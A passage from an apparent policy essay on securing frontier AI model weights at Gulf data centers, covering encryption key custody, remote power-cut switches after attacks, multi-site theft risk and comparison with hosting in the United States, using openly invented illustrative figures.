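If the weights travel encrypted, the developer also has to decide who keeps the key. The safest arrangement is to keep it on the developer's own server in its home country, outside the reach of the host country's courts and police. At least two people at the developer should be able to stop the server from releasing the key at any hour.

Hosts have good reasons to dislike remote keys. In its announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to help governments build "sovereign AI capability," but a model that stops working when a company in California withholds a key gives a government little sovereignty. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. An agency that relied on them would want them to keep working during a war or a diplomatic quarrel, when the link to the United States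 might fail or the Americans might cut it. Brookings worries about the leverage a host gains over the United States, but remote keys also give the United States leverage over the host.

A local key server would solve the host's problem but give up most of the protection. A compromise is to run two kinds of model. The host could fully control one with published weights, which would keep working whatever happened, and the developer could keep the key to the better one. In a crisis, government services would then get worse but not stop. The host would have to accept that it was renting the better model, and it is better to argue about that before construction than during an emergency.

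### When the guards leave

An attack on a data center can end years of careful custody within hours. After the drones hit the Amazon sites, fires and water damaged the buildings, and in mid-September the damaged facility in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions. Few of the people who fight such fires, inspect the structure and repair the cooling will have been vetted to work near valuable weights. If the drives had held a readable frontier model, its owner would have needed to account for all of those people for six months.

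The first protection is to cut the power before the guards leave, but the planned redesign could make this harder. According to The Straits Times, the redesign will probably include backup power and cooling. In an evacuation, these would keep the machines running and the weights readable in memory after everyone had left. The emergency switch therefore has to cut the backup supply as well, and the developer should be able to operate it from abroad in case the guards can't reach it.

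The following figures, also invented, illustrate the value of the switch. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an attack that drives out the guards, and that in half of these cases someone able to extract the weights gets in before the guards return. Without a shutdown, this adds 2.5% a year to $q$, or about 12% over five years. A switch that works four times out of five reduces this to 0.5% a year, or 2.5% over five years. If the loss would be $10 billion, the switch saves almost $1 billion on average, and requires only some wiring and regular drills. The drills matter because people who haven't practiced can fail in an emergency, as the crew of the EP-3E did when they left a laptop full of classified material undamaged after hardly ever practicing its destruction.

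The rest of the redesign makes custody easier in some ways and harder in others. An underground hall is easier to guard because it has few entrances, and its staff may not have to leave during a raid. But a network of sites needs a custody team for each one. If each site had an independent 1% chance of theft by staff every year, five sites would have a 22% chance of at least one theft over five years, compared with 5% for a single site. Spreading the machines out therefore protects them from missiles but makes theft of the weights more likely. The developer can limit this tradeoff by keeping its best model at the strongest site and sending less valuable ones to the others.

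After an evacuation, the developer can claim *no usable copy* only if the power went off in time. The shutdown log would then be the contract's most important record, so each entry should go straight to a computer outside the country.

### The same problem at home

The same problem exists outside the Gulf. A copy made in Virginia leaves no more trace than one made in Abu Dhabi, and the Los Alamos drives vanished from a vault in New Mexico. A developer is wrong to treat its own buildings as safe by definition, because no inspection could show that its staff had never copied the weights.

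Hosting a model in the Gulf instead of the United States changes how likely copying is and what people can do about it. In the United States, the holder of the weights is often the developer itself or a cloud company with a large business to lose, and neither has much reason to steal the model. Prosecutors can get search warrants, compel testimony and jail an employee who sells a copy. In the UAE, they would need help from a government that might be protecting the thief or might have stolen the model itself. American intelligence services partly make up for this because they have wider legal freedom to eavesdrop abroad than at home, but what they learn may be too secret to use in court.

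Hosting in the United States has a real but limited advantage. Even with its domestic investigative powers, the FBI learned of the extra copies in the Wen Ho Lee case only from his lawyers. American courts can also order a company to hand over information, so a developer that fears its own government gains nothing by hosting at home.

A developer that hosts in the Gulf will still have the weights at home, so the Gulf site adds to the existing risk. Suppose that each home site has a 1% yearly chance of an undetected copy and the Gulf site 3%. With one home site, the chance of a copy over five years is 4.9%. Adding a second home site raises it to 9.6%, while adding a Gulf site raises it to 18.3%. On these invented figures, the Gulf site has to be worth about $0.9 billion more than the same building at home, not $1.4 billion more. If the developer can't get enough electricity at home for several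 years, a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi might well be worth that much, at least for models whose theft would mainly cost money.

In Abu Dhabi, a developer could claim *no opportunity* to copy a running model's weights as long as people it trusted continuously controlled the doors, drives and cables. It would need the same evidence at home, but there it could choose the guards and would be less likely to have to evacuate them.
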